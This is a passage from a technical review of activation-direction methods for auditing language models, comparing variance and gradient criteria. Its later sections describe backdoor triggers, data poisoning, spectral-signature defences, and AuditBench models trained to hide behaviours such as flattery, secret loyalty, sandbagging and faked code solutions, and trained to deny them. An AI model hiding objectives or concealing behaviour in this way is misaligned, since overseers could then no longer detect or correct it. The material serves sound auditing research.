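reaches that minimum. Substituting it back gives ΣGΦ = ΦS_k² and GΣΨ = ΨS_k². These are the eigenvectors from the linear case, found without regression.

It also follows that ΣΨ = ΦS_k, so each column of Φ is the activation pattern, in the sense of Haufe and colleagues, of the matching column of Ψ. The columns of Ψ are reading directions, and the columns of Φ are writing directions.

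In the four-coordinate layer, using w for both reading and rebuilding would be enough to reproduce y. But rebuilding along w would set the trigger to about 0.08 times y on ordinary inputs, and the trigger is only ever 0 or 1. The pattern (10, 4, 0.2, 0.001) instead rebuilds the activation that typically goes with a given value of y, so a later nonlinear computation is more likely to respond normally. The pattern also moves the unread coordinate, so steering along it carries the same risk of side effects as steering along a PLS direction.

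Gradients also reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose a noiseless linear map depends on only 10 directions out of 4,096. A result by Otto and colleagues implies that regression on fewer than 4,096 input-output pairs leaves infinitely many candidates for those directions. Ten gradients, each taken for a random combination of the outputs, are almost always enough to find them. But Σ still has to come from sampled activations, so a trigger that never fires in the audit data gets no weight.

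### What breaks in a nonlinear network

When J changes from input to input, the trace no longer equals the error. Otto and colleagues show that if activations follow a normal distribution, the trace is an upper limit on the error of the best prediction of y from the retained numbers. For example, suppose y = h², where h is normal with mean zero and variance s². Discarding h gives an error of 2s⁴, the variance of y, while the upper limit is 4s⁴. Linear regression would give h no weight, because h and h² are uncorrelated, so the gradient and regression methods no longer agree.

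Activations are not normally distributed, so the limit can fail badly, as it does for the gated trigger from the discussion of sensitivity. That trigger affects y through the term 20·max(0, h₄ − 0.5). Its entry in G is 0.04 and its variance is 0.0001, so the error from discarding it should be at most 0.000004. The true error is 0.01, which is 2,500 times as large. Averaging Σ and G separately loses the link between the trigger's movement and y's response to it.

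Control theorists have extended balancing to nonlinear systems by making each singular value a function of the component's own value (Corbin and Kramer, 2026, *Nonlinear Balanced Truncation Model Reduction Through Scalable Taylor Series*). This suits a gate, which matters only above its threshold. But the singular values are no longer unique, and finding them requires solving difficult partial differential equations. Corbin and Kramer approximate the solutions with Taylor series around the origin. A series around the gate's "off" state would not capture the gate's effect, because every derivative there is zero.

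### Predicting a jet of fluid

Otto and colleagues first tried CoBRAS on a system of three variables, in which the third varies little but multiplies the other two. When they reduced the system to two variables, the CoBRAS model predicted about as accurately as the one from TrOOP, a method that adjusts its directions by gradient descent until the small model's predictions match the full simulation.

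The harder test was a simulated jet with 100,000 variables. They reduced these to 40 and compared predictions on 25 new disturbances. PCA reconstructed the state of the jet better than CoBRAS at nearly all times, but the model built on it failed to predict that the disturbance would grow. The researchers think this is because the high-variance components lay mostly downstream, while the disturbance started upstream. CoBRAS captured the early growth but became inaccurate later, and at some model sizes its predictions diverged on the larger disturbances. Starting TrOOP from the CoBRAS directions gave much better forecasts at late times.

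This is strong evidence that a good reconstruction can be a poor basis for prediction. But researchers pick fluid problems like this one because PCA struggles with them, so the result is weaker evidence about language models.

### The Local Interaction Basis

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, applied a similar idea to neural networks. They wanted to describe each layer by directions that matter downstream and that interact with as few directions in the next layer as possible. The procedure runs backwards from the last layer:

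1. Centre the activations, run PCA, drop components with almost no variance and whiten the rest.
2. On every input, compute the Jacobian from the whitened activations to the next layer's chosen features.
3. Stack these Jacobians and take their singular value decomposition.
4. Drop directions with singular values near zero, and scale the others by their singular values.

Whitening replaces J with JΣ^(1/2), so the sensitivity matrix becomes Σ^(1/2)GΣ^(1/2). If q is one of its eigenvectors, the corresponding reading direction in the original space is r = Σ^(−1/2)q, and

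GΣr = GΣ^(1/2)q = λΣ^(−1/2)q = λr.

For the same target, the Local Interaction Basis therefore has the same reading directions as CoBRAS.

The backward recursion deals with the copying problem that affects regressions between layers. It scales each layer's features by their importance to later layers. If the residual stream carries a quantity forward but nothing uses it, the quantity gets no weight at the end and therefore none in earlier layers.

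### Results in small networks

Bushnaq and colleagues first tested the new basis on a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, training five copies from different random seeds. Researchers already knew that such networks represent the numbers as waves of a few frequencies and combine them. In the middle layer, PCA found about 14 features across the five copies that the networks didn't appear to use, while the new basis found 3.

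The new features were not clearly easier to interpret than PCA's. In four of the five copies, PCA found at least as many features dominated by a single frequency as the new basis did. In the fifth, the new basis found 13 and PCA found 5. The researchers also removed interactions between features, weakest first, until accuracy fell below 99.9%. The new basis needed fewer interactions than PCA across the attention layer in all five copies, but in only three across the next layer.

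The other small test used networks with two hidden layers that sort CIFAR-10 images into ten classes. These networks were only about 47% accurate. In every layer of all five copies, the new basis needed fewer interactions than PCA. In the copy examined most closely, 25 interactions between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original.

It also isolated one direction per layer that separates animals from vehicles, a distinction that PCA spread over several directions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the last layer's direction alone scored 0.932, and the whole network scored 0.946. The animal-or-vehicle label explained only 54% of the variance along the direction. To test whether the rest was noise or a second function, the researchers replaced each image's value along it with the average for the image's true category, which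 raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%.

That is good evidence that the network uses the direction to tell animals from vehicles. But it doesn't rule out a second function, because the edit also gave the network part of the answer, which could have helped more than losing the second function hurt.

### Why it did not help with GPT-2

On GPT-2 small, Bushnaq and colleagues found that the new basis was no easier to interpret than PCA. A token's position in the text explained about 97% of the variance in the basis's first four directions, and PCA found much the same. Most of the other directions they inspected had no clear meaning. One had its largest values on the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but this didn't explain any of its moderate values.

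In either basis, 80–95% of the interactions across attention and feedforward layers could be removed before the prediction loss rose by 0.1. The new basis allowed slightly more removals, but the difference was noisy. The new basis did consistently better on a much smaller language model, for which there was also more data relative to the model's size.

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect the method fails because it assumes a layer has no more features than dimensions. A language model may represent many more by giving them overlapping directions and activating only a few at a time, an arrangement called superposition. Suppose three equally common features point 120° apart in a plane, and later layers read all three equally strongly. Σ and G are then both multiples of the identity, so every direction in the plane gets the same score, and no two perpendicular axes can match all three features.

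Superposition is a plausible explanation, but two others would produce similar results. One is that features with similar eigenvalues are hard to separate, even if there are no more features than dimensions. If two independent features have equal variance and equal influence, any rotation of the pair scores as well as the features themselves, so small sampling errors determine which rotation the method returns.

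The other possibility is that averaging over contexts makes sensitivity almost uniform across directions, as Salfati reported for this model. If G were a multiple of the identity, ΣG would be a multiple of Σ and the new basis would be the principal components, which would explain why the two bases looked so alike. But other experiments found that sensitivity in GPT-2 does differ between directions, so this can be only part of the explanation.

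### Training a dictionary on the model's output

A sparse autoencoder can have more features than dimensions, which removes the assumption that Bushnaq and colleagues blame. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained such dictionaries to preserve the model's output instead of its activations. They compared three losses:

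- Reconstruction: ‖h − ĥ‖² + φ‖z‖₁
- End-to-end: KL + φ‖z‖₁
- End-to-end with later layers: KL + φ‖z‖₁ + β × (average squared error at later layers)

Here ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and φ and β set how much each term counts. KL is the divergence between the model's next-token prediction with ĥ inserted and its original prediction. The model's own weights stay fixed.

For a small error e = h − ĥ, the divergence is approximately ½eᵀJᵀFJe. End-to-end training therefore weights each error by how sensitive the output is to it in that context, which an averaged matrix such as G cannot do. In the four-coordinate layer, a missing trigger accounts for a millionth of the activation variance but 0.2% of the variance of y, so a loss based on y gives it about 2,000 times as much relative weight.

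The main experiments used layer 6 of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 46,080 entries. The table compares three dictionaries that raise the model's prediction loss by similar amounts.

| Training loss | Features active per token | Features in use overall | Rise in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

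With the same number of active features, both end-to-end dictionaries raised the loss less than 45% as much as the reconstruction dictionary did. They took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but training the reconstruction dictionary on twice the data or giving it more entries did not noticeably reduce the difference in loss.

The plain end-to-end dictionary preserved the output but not the computation. Its activations differed much more from the originals at every later layer, and training from another random seed gave quite different features. We can see why in the four-coordinate layer. The rebuilt activation (0, 0, 0, y/10) gives the correct y on every input, although it passes everything through the trigger. A dictionary would need only two entries to produce this activation, one for positive y and one for negative. The penalty on coefficient size even favours the most sensitive direction,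 which needs the smallest coefficient to produce a given y and is 79% trigger by squared length. A dictionary trained this way can depend on pathways the model rarely uses, much as a patch can activate a dormant direction.

Adding the errors at later layers largely fixed this. The activations then followed nearly the same path as with the reconstruction dictionary, and the features recurred across seeds. The reconstruction dictionary's features recurred too. This is consistent with the instability that Delisle and Tan found in the same model, because Braun and colleagues' losses all penalize coefficient size, which made features recur in Delisle and Tan's experiments too.

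To compare interpretability, Braun and colleagues used one language model to describe each feature and another to predict its activations from the description. The later-layer dictionary scored no differently from the reconstruction dictionary when the two had similar numbers of active features, but it scored higher in two of the three layers when they raised the loss by similar amounts.

These results are good evidence that training a dictionary on reconstruction error wastes capacity on content that isn't needed to produce GPT-2's output. They don't establish that each feature is more influential, and Lee and Heimersheim's comparison suggests otherwise. The dictionary as a whole explains the output better partly because the loss rewards it for doing so.

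### Letting gradients choose the active features

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, kept the reconstruction loss but used gradients to decide which features are active. Where a TopK autoencoder ranks feature i by its coefficient zᵢ alone, theirs uses

zᵢ + βzᵢ|dᵢᵀg|,

where dᵢ is the feature's direction and g is the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to the activation. To first order, zᵢ|dᵢᵀg| is how much the loss would change if the feature were removed. The features that survive then learn to reconstruct the activation, so training pushes the dictionary towards directions with more influence.

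They chose this approach after finding that the length of a random perturbation was a poor predictor of its effect on the loss. Perturbations of the same length could differ a thousandfold in effect, depending on their direction. The gradient predicted the effects much better, especially for small perturbations and in later layers.

In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the new dictionaries reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary TopK ones and degraded the model's predictions slightly less. With 32 features active, 34% of the dictionary went unused, compared with 43% for TopK and 29% for end-to-end training. Three human raters, who didn't know which method had produced each feature, found the gradient and TopK features about equally interpretable.

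The largest gain was in steering. For each feature, the researchers found the tokens that its direction promotes most when multiplied by the model's output weights. They then added the direction to activations and measured how much more likely those tokens became. The average increase was more than five times that for TopK features, with less effect on other tokens. The strongest features in the two dictionaries had similar effects, so most of the improvement came from fewer features that did nothing.

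This test favours features that act on the output directly. It would miss a feature whose effect depends on a later attention head, and it measures control over single tokens, not over behaviour. A more basic drawback is that the selection rule uses the gradient of the prediction loss, which depends on the actual next token. Which features count as active therefore depends partly on text the model hasn't yet processed. An auditor who wants to know what the model represents at a given token might prefer to use the gradient only during training.

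Olmo and colleagues acknowledge that the rule also relies on local gradients, which are a weak guide to the effects of larger steps. A feature behind a closed gate therefore gets no bonus, even if a larger step would open the gate.

### Comparing projections in ESPACE

Sakr and Khailany (2024), in *ESPACE*, compared variance with output-aware rules in much larger models. Their goal was compression. Before each large matrix multiplication, they project the activation onto a fixed set of perpendicular directions, which lets them store a smaller matrix. They tried six ways of choosing those directions:

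- the top eigenvectors of Σ, computed without centring
- the top eigenvectors of ΣG + GΣ, where G comes from the weights of the next matrix
- the same construction, with gradients of the final prediction loss in place of those weights
- a variant of each that stops large activations from dominating

They applied each of the six choices to one layer at a time in five models, without retraining, and measured perplexity. The best choice varied from layer to layer with no clear pattern, but in most layers it was one of the four that take the output into account. This is the most direct comparison available at this scale, but it is not strong evidence for taking the output into account, because one of those four would be best about two-thirds of the time even if all six were equally good.

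The headline results can't answer the question, because they use the best of the six options in each layer. Shrinking a 22-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 by 20% without retraining raised its perplexity from 6.55 to 6.61. Compressing Llama 2 7B by about 50% raised its perplexity from 5.06 to 5.67, but that result required retraining on 200 billion tokens.

The formula may also understate what gradients can contribute. ΣG is not symmetric, so its eigenvectors are usually not perpendicular, and Sakr and Khailany symmetrize it to get perpendicular ones. For the original single output of the four-coordinate layer, the top eigenvector of ΣG + GΣ lies exactly halfway between the reading direction w and its pattern Σw. Halfway directions of this kind inflate the effect of a patch. Keeping only this direction would produce a reconstructed output with a standard deviation about 25 times that of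 y.

This happens because the derivation maximizes the covariance between the true and rebuilt outputs and replaces the size of the rebuilt output with a fixed upper limit. Including the second eigenvector removes the problem, because w lies in the span of the two. ESPACE keeps hundreds or thousands of directions per layer, so the effect is probably much milder in practice. An auditor who wants only a few directions would do better to keep the separate reading and writing directions from CoBRAS.

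### Variance and gradients on two sides of a weight matrix

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) multiplies activation and gradient covariances to rank parts of a model's weights, and uses the ranking to separate memorized text from more general abilities.

Let a be the activation entering a weight matrix and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. Changing the matrix by a small multiple of uvᵀ changes the loss in proportion to (uᵀg)(vᵀa). If the two factors are independent, the mean square is

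E[(uᵀg)²] × E[(vᵀa)²].

The K-FAC approximation to the curvature of the loss (how sharply the loss bends as the weights change) resembles variance times sensitivity, but the variance is measured at the weight matrix's input and the sensitivity at its output. It therefore ranks connections between the input and output spaces, not directions within one space.

*AI Engram* (2026) uses the same approximation to look for memories in a model's weights, but simplifies it by assuming that the gradient covariance is equal in every direction. This leaves a ranking by activation covariance alone.

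Merullo and colleagues estimated both covariances for the language model OLMo-2 7B on about 20 million tokens. They kept only the components that made up the top 60% of the total curvature in two of the feedforward matrices in each of three late layers. The share of memorized training passages that the model could continue word for word fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. For famous quotations, which they had not used to tune the edit, it fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Perplexity rose from 19.0 to 22.8.

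| Ability | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model produced exactly the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On factual recall, accuracy fell most for rare facts. It fell by 78% for company chief executives but hardly changed for the largest city in a country.

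Merullo and colleagues attribute this to averaging. A single memorized passage can depend sharply on particular weights, but each passage depends on different ones, so the components used for memorization have little curvature averaged over the whole dataset. Curvature from mechanisms that many inputs share adds up, so those mechanisms rank near the top. Averaging similarly hides the trigger in the four-coordinate layer.

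It is less clear how much the gradients add. For comparison, the researchers removed the smallest singular components of the weights, which requires no activations or gradients. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this left 17.5% of the quotations intact at slightly lower perplexity, almost matching the curvature method. The curvature method had a clearer advantage in the 1-billion-parameter model, where it left 28% of the quotations intact, compared with 40% for removing singular components. It also did better in an image classifier trained with some random labels. Both methods cut memorized labels in the classifier from 82% to 3.5%, but accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7% with the curvature method and only to 67.8% with the removal of singular components.

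The bottom of this ranking may be as useful to an auditor as the top. Like arithmetic and recall of obscure facts, a behaviour that appears only under rare conditions would probably rely on low-curvature components. Removing those components and looking for changes in behaviour could reveal that such a behaviour exists, but the auditor would still have to distinguish it from everything else the edit damaged.

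## Which criterion serves which audit question

An auditor may want to detect a known concept in a model's activations, test whether a direction drives a behaviour, or find a behaviour that nobody has named. These tasks need different selection rules. A detector only has to correlate with its concept on new inputs. A direction that drives behaviour must change the output when an experimenter changes it. A search for an unknown behaviour succeeds only if the rule ranks that behaviour's direction high enough for someone to examine it.

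### Detecting a known concept

CCA with a ridge penalty suits detection because it directly targets correlation, and it gave Sadeghi and Becker their best probes. For detection, the model doesn't have to use the direction. In the four-coordinate layer, coordinate 1 could serve as a crude alarm for high values of y, although the later computation doesn't use it. The alarm would fail on any inputs where coordinates 1 and 2 were no longer correlated.

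The main cost is labelled examples. Suppose the auditor knows what sets off the trigger in coordinate 4 and collects N inputs that contain it, along with many that don't. The true mean difference is (0, 0, 0, 1), but the other coordinates add sampling error with a total variance of about 104/N. The cosine between the estimated and true directions is therefore about

1 / √(1 + 104/N),

which is 0.10 for one example, 0.70 for a hundred and 0.90 for about 440. Ordinary inputs would supply 440 examples only once in 4.4 million. If the auditor can instead write two inputs that differ only in the trigger, the other coordinates cancel and a single pair may be enough.

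A false positive usually means the probe has found something else that correlates with the label, such as the full stops in Llorente-Saguer's harmful prompts. A probe can also memorize which label goes with which word. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* by training a second probe on the same inputs, with a random label for each word type, and subtracting its score from the first probe's. This control detects memorization but not the full stops, because random labels break the link between punctuation and harm. Only better-balanced examples can expose that kind of error.

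Even a good detector is hard to use when the concept is rare. At a 1% false-alarm rate, Llorente-Saguer's mean difference detected 71% of harmful prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 were harmful, it would detect 71 of the 100 harmful prompts in a million and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

### Testing whether a direction drives behaviour

Testing whether a direction drives behaviour requires an intervention, and the ranking rules can only supply candidates for it. Gradients combined with variance give a reasonable shortlist, as does the mean difference if the auditor has labels. The auditor also needs prompts on which the behaviour could occur, and enough access to change activations while the model runs. The test can give a false positive if the intervention damages the model generally or activates a dormant pathway. It can give a false negative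 if the auditor intervenes at the wrong token, if the step is too small to open a gate, or if other components compensate for the change.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested how well probe weights and gradients identify the features that affect an answer. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to respond deceptively to factual statements with "True" or "False". Following Bürger and colleagues, they fitted a truth direction w at layer 20 by regressing the activations on whether each statement was true and whether it was negated. If truth and negation are uncorrelated in the data, w is the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements, which is also the first PLS component. The direction scored 0.98 at separating true from false statements, where 0.5 is chance.

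They then split the direction into the features of a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 entries. If feature i fires with strength fᵢ along direction dᵢ, the probe's reading is approximately

wᵀh ≈ f₁(wᵀd₁) + f₂(wᵀd₂) + …

They ranked the features in two ways:

- by probe alignment, |wᵀdᵢ|
- by gradient sensitivity, the average size of ∂M/∂fᵢ, where M is the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False"

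The lists shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. Overlaps of 0.02 and 2.4 would be expected by chance, so the lists are related, but nearly nine in ten of the features differ.

Tiwari and colleagues ablated 16 features at a time by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activation for each one. One set contained features that ranked high on both lists. Another came from a learned mask, which gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1. The mask is trained to make the weighted features reproduce the probe's reading, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero. It therefore reflects both how strongly each feature fires and how it aligns with the probe.

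| Features ablated (16 in each set) | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Learned mask | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Highest probe alignment | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

After every ablation the model still gave a valid "True" or "False", so the flips did not come from garbled output. The amount removed does not explain the ranking either. The features with the highest probe alignment made up 13.9% of the activation's length, and the features high on both lists made up 5.7%, but removing the first group flipped half as many answers as removing the second.

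Tiwari and colleagues also ranked features on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half. Ablating features high on both lists flipped 12.2% of answers, ablating an equal number high only on the probe's list flipped 8.5%, and ablating random features flipped 1.0%. Features high on both lists also flipped more answers than those high only on the probe's list across five resamples of the full data, where the gap was wider (10.5% against 5.9%).

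Removing the whole truth direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction does affect behaviour, although the title suggests that the probe had found something the model doesn't use. The mask, which relied on the probe, flipped nearly as many with 16 features. Ranking features by their angle to the probe failed. A feature can align closely with the probe but hardly ever fire, and the gradient ranking has the same weakness, since it measures the response per unit of movement. Ranking by gradient times activation would have estimated each feature's realized influence, but Tiwari and colleagues did not ablate a set ranked that way. The experiment therefore doesn't show that gradients are a poor guide once an auditor accounts for activation.

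The random control was also easy to beat. Most features of a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given input, so ablating 16 at random probably removes almost nothing. Random ablation hardly changed the model's predictions, whereas ablating the features high on both lists changed them by 0.11 nats and ablating those with the highest probe alignment changed them by 0.05. Random features that activate as often and as strongly as the candidates would have been a fairer comparison.

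It is also unclear what the effective features represent. In a run on 800 statements, ablating the features high on both lists flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". Tiwari and colleagues take this consistency as a sign of causal control. But the model had answered "True" 710 times before the ablation, so most of the possible flips were in that direction. The ablation flipped 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the ablation did not make the model more honest. The gradient ranking favours any feature that promotes "True" over "False", so these features may carry a general lean towards answering "True" as well as information about truth.

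The result also depends on how many features are removed. Flips rose to 31% when the researchers removed 96 features from the overlap between the lists, but fell to 10% when they removed 126. The lower-ranked features pushed the answer the other way, so removing them cancelled part of the effect. An auditor who tested only the largest set would have greatly underestimated the overlap's effect.

Two further checks from the study are relevant to explaining a probe through its features. The researchers considered a logistic regression probe, which reached at least 98% training accuracy at every penalty strength they tried. They left it out of the main study because the 30 features with the largest weights changed almost completely between the weakest and strongest penalties (their overlap was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1). In another model, Qwen3-8B, they tried a probe that detects code written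 to cheat its tests. About 74% of that probe's signal lay in the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Ablating features flipped about a third of the probe's predictions on rebuilt activations but almost none on the original ones.

### A readable variable that did not govern choices

The probe direction in the truth experiment influenced the model's answers, but a similar direction in *Representation Without Control* had little effect. People take different risks after a loss depending on whether it is settled or only on paper. The experimenters wrote 756 pairs of prompts about settled and unsettled outcomes and computed the mean difference between the two versions at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B. The settled version scored higher along this direction 91% of the time on new pairs and 81% of the time on the casino and investment prompts used to study choices.

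They then added multiples of the direction while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 francs and a level of risk between 1 and 5. The median change in both was zero at every strength. Pushing towards "settled" raised the average wager by 7 to 15 francs, but pushing the other way also raised it, by 12 francs. Natural variation along the direction didn't predict choices either. Within matched pairs, the difference in score had a correlation of 0.07 with the difference in wager and 0.001 with the difference in risk.

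An auditor could easily have missed this without the matched pairs. Across individual prompts, an increase of one standard deviation along the direction was associated with a wager 84 francs higher. After the experimenters controlled for the prompt's subject, the amount at stake and similar features, the difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer statistically significant.

The null result is good evidence that this direction does not control wagers from this layer and token, but the model may still use the variable elsewhere. The experimenters intervened only at the last token, and Shafran and Geva's coloured-boxes example shows that the same direction can have a much larger effect at an earlier word. The largest push, 150 units, may also have been modest. If the experimenters measured scores along the same unit vector as the push, settled and unsettled prompts differed on average by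 417 units in the training pairs and 137 in the prompts about choices. In a rougher test, they asked the model to classify outcomes. A push of 100 units raised the share it called settled from 14% to 20%, and the opposite push lowered it to 12%. The direction may therefore affect judgements about the variable without affecting the wager.

### Finding behaviour nobody has named

When the behaviour is unknown, the auditor has no label and often no obvious target. PCA and sparse autoencoders need neither, so they are the natural starting point. Gradients of the whole output distribution also work without a hypothesis, and they can expose low-variance directions that strongly affect the output. PLS, CCA and reduced-rank regression can use the next-token scores or a later layer as the target, but they then rank first the directions that explain the most about ordinary text.

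All these rules depend on averages over the audit data. If the trigger fires on one input in 10,000, the chance that it fires at least once in n random inputs is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

| Inputs sampled | Expected firings | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

Some rules depend heavily on whether the sample contains a firing, and others hardly at all. The next table gives the value each rule would assign to coordinate 4 when y = h₂ + 5h₃ + 10h₄.

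| Quantity for coordinate 4 | No firing | One firing in 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance (PCA) | 0 | 0.0001, the lowest of the four |
| Squared response (sensitivity) | 100, the highest of the four | 100 |
| Squared response if the trigger is gated | 0 | 0.04 |
| Covariance with y (PLS) | 0 | about 0.001, the lowest of the four |
| Weight without a penalty (CCA, reduced-rank regression) | undetermined | about 10 |
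| Variance times squared response | 0 | 0.01, out of a total of 5.01 |

If the trigger never fires in the sample, only sensitivity can identify it, and even sensitivity fails if the trigger sits behind a closed gate. PCA and CCA can miss the trigger even when the sample contains it, because PCA still ranks coordinate 4 last and the ridge penalty that CCA needs in a real layer would shrink that coordinate's weight almost to zero.

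A search that finds no instance of a behaviour is weak evidence that the model lacks it. If the behaviour never appears in n random inputs, the auditor can be 95% confident only that it occurs on fewer than about 3 inputs in n. Testing 10,000 inputs therefore can't rule out behaviours that occur on fewer than about one input in 3,300. The calculation also assumes that the audit data resemble the inputs the model will get in use. If an attacker chose a secret phrase to trigger the behaviour, that phrase may never appear in ordinary text, in which case a larger random sample won't help.

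Choosing inputs well can help more than changing the rule for choosing directions. Suppose the auditor suspects that a certain topic sets off the trigger and samples only prompts about that topic. If the trigger fires on one in 100 of them, a sample of 300 prompts has a 95% chance of including at least one firing. The trigger's correlation with y rises from 0.04 to 0.41, and the share of y's variance it explains rises from 0.2% to 17%. PCA still ranks it last because its variance is only 0.01.

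### Detecting planted backdoors through variance

Choosing directions by variance has had some success in detecting backdoors in image classifiers. An attacker adds a small mark, such as a coloured pixel, to some training images and gives them the wrong label. The trained classifier then works normally except on images with the mark. To detect the planted images, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, train a classifier on all the data and find the first principal component of its activations for each label. They then remove the images with the largest squared projections onto that component and train a new classifier on the rest.

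To see why this can work, let ε be the share of planted images under one label and Δ the difference between the average activations of planted and clean images. The combined covariance is

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_planted + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The last term adds variance along Δ, and if it is large enough the first principal component turns towards Δ. Let σ² be the largest variance along any direction within either group. Tran and colleagues prove that the component separates the groups almost completely if

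‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

A gap of 7.7σ is enough when 10% of the images are planted, 11σ when 5% are, and 245σ when one in 10,000 is. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so smaller gaps may work. In the four-coordinate layer σ is about 10, so the trigger would have to change its coordinate by about 2,460 to meet the condition, but it changes the coordinate by only 1.

Tran and colleagues planted 250 or 500 marked images among 5,000 clean ones. Before the removal step, most classifiers trained on this data gave the attacker's label to about 90% or more of marked test images. Afterwards, the rate was usually within about one percentage point of the rate for a classifier trained on clean data. The method did not work on the raw images. Tran and colleagues argue that training amplifies the mark because it predicts the label so well, and that this gives the planted images a distinctive activation.

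The approach fails when clean images vary more along some other direction. SPECTRE, a 2021 successor, addresses this by first whitening the activations with a covariance estimated for the clean images alone. The planted images then stand out if they add enough variance along their own direction.

Ordinary whitening would not reliably expose the planted direction. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) explains that whitening with the covariance of all the data gives every direction the same variance, including the planted one, so PCA can't distinguish it from the others. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, which limits the effect of a small group of unusual inputs on the covariance.

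SPECTRE removed 124 of 125 planted images in one test. The same procedure removed 51 with ordinary whitening and none without whitening. The backdoor in that classifier still worked on 83% of marked images after the original method, compared with 0% after SPECTRE. But SPECTRE first keeps only the top principal components, because estimating a covariance robustly in thousands of dimensions takes too much data. When this number was fixed at 20, SPECTRE missed every planted image in at least one attack, so it sets the number separately for each dataset.

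These defences start from training data that contain the attacker's examples, but an auditor of a finished language model may have no such data. The attacker's examples also make up much more than one in 10,000 of the training data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that attacks on models trained on program code always succeeded with only 1% of the data poisoned. At that rate, Tran and colleagues' condition requires a gap of 24σ.

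Whitening would move a rare trigger up the PCA ranking but might not reveal it. Suppose coordinate 4 also carries background noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. One firing then shifts it by 100 standard deviations, and whitening with the clean covariance gives the coordinate a variance of about 2 instead of 1. But in a layer with 4,096 dimensions, sampling noise in 10,000 inputs could produce a component with a variance of about 2.7 even if the auditor knew the clean covariance exactly, so PCA could easily rank noise above the trigger.

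### Auditing models with hidden behaviours

In more recent tests, researchers hide a behaviour in a language model and auditors try to find it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four human teams found the hidden objective in a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and others. They also report that access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify the underperforming models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), which used five fine-tuned models.

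In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country. They trained some versions on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour, then trained all of them not to admit to it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model with different tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded if any guess was right.

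With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the target to complete, raised this to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. A steering direction meant to make the target more honest reduced success to 22.3%, because steered targets often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent investigated those faults.

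Internal tools helped with some models. For models trained on documents and then on examples of not confessing, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with conversation alone to 46.9% with tools that used activations. One such model opposed AI regulation. Conversation alone exposed this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, and adding a sparse autoencoder raised that to 8. The agent saw features related to AI governance in the autoencoder's output and asked about them. But a tool that described activations in words succeeded in 14 runs, and two of the tools that only generated prompts succeeded in 15. Against models with stronger training not to confess, the internal tools did slightly worse on average than conversation alone.

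The choice of audit data probably explains one clear failure. One hidden behaviour in the set was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and no internal tool helped find it. The sparse autoencoder and two other tools used activations from 50 generic prompts, which presumably included no message from such a researcher. A tool that had the model generate user messages did work. It produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the missing condition. This tool succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on models with the weaker training against confession.

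Finding a relevant feature was not always enough to expose the behavior. For a model that faked solutions to programming problems, the autoencoder listed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general coding questions and never tested whether the model faked solutions. A more capable agent might have done better, so the low scores partly reflect the agent's limits. AuditBench also did not include a rule that chooses directions by gradients, so it does not directly compare variance with sensitivity.

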